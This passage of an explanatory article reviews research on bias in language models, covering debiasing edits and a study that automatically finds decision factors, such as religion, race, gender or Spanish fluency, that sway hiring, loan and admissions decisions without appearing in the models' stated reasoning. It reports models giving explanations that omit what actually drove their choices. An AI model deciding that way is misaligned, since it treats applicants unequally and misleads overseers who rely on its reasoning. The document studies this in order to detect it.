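Removing the features changed the invented patients greatly but barely changed the judgements, even though more features were removed in the judgement task. A simple instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five decision tests, which also covered pain medication, so the gap in judgements could be reduced, though not by removing these features.

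Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes. Their tool could also have missed some information about race, so the two tasks might still share a cause that the edit did not remove. But the feature that drove much of the stereotyping in invented patients can't explain the decisions.

Other edits have had partial success. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) reduced gender bias in predicting text and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) neutralised the ten most biased attention heads (components that pass information between words), but average bias fell only from 34% to 27%. Hirundo's removal of political alignment from Qwen3-Coder suggests that the effects of political training can spread to code.

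### Factors missing from the stated reasoning

A model's own explanation often doesn't help to identify the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when Karvonen and Marks changed the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that could affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion.
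2. It plans how to add and remove each factor, which gives two versions of every application. A judge model discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test looks at the pairs with different decisions. If the factor had no effect, about half of them would favour each version.
5. Another model checks the reasoning in those pairs. A significant factor counts as hidden if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of them.

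Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models in hiring, loans and university admissions. Every hidden gender effect they found favoured women, and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and QwQ-32B had hidden gender effects in all three tasks. Only Claude had hidden effects of race or ethnicity in all three. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

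The method leaves out factors that appear openly in a model's reasoning, so a model with no hidden effect may still treat groups differently. One racial factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, so the method found fewer hidden effects in Grok.

The disparity runs in the same direction in all three tasks, but all three are yes-or-no decisions on an application. That direction also differs from the stereotypes that models often write into stories. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that overcorrection in safety training could explain such a reversal, but they have no direct evidence for this. They propose comparing a model before and after post-training, or testing whether models favour women both for jobs such as nurse and for jobs such as engineer.

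They also took three factors that were hidden in only one task and tested them in the other two.

| Change in acceptance rate, in percentage points | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | +4.0 (original finding) | −0.5 (p = 0.77) | +4.8 (p = 0.19) |
| Proficient English | +21.5 (p < 0.001) | +2.1 to +4.8 (original finding) | Not tested |
| Formal writing | −1.3 (p = 0.15) | +3.3 to +4.4 (original finding) | Not tested |

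The effect of English proficiency carried over to hiring and was much larger there, but it was no longer hidden, since the model cited proficiency in 79% of its reasoning. Formal writing showed no sign of helping in hiring. Two combinations were left untested because models already mentioned the factor openly.

The result for Spanish is unclear. The effect in admissions wasn't significant, but it was larger than the original effect in hiring, so it may well have persisted. The loan test used Gemma 3 12B, whereas the original finding came from QwQ-32B, so the model changed along with the task.

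A follow-up tested whether models preferred Spanish speakers because they value a second language, which would mean the cue matters because it carries relevant information. In hiring decisions by four models, fluent Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while French changed it by −0.5 to +2 points and German by −2.5 to +1. If models valued any second language, French and German should have helped too, so ethnicity may play a part. But Spanish is also more useful to many American employers, and none of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

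The study also compared QwQ-32B, whose training rewarded verifiably correct answers, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training. The two had the same number of hidden biases in loan decisions. But a loan decision has no correct answer to check, so this result doesn't refute the idea that checkable answers reduce disparities. A better test would give both models the same coding problems in Standard English and African American Vernacular English. If rewarding correct answers narrows gaps between users, QwQ's accuracy should differ less between the two dialects.
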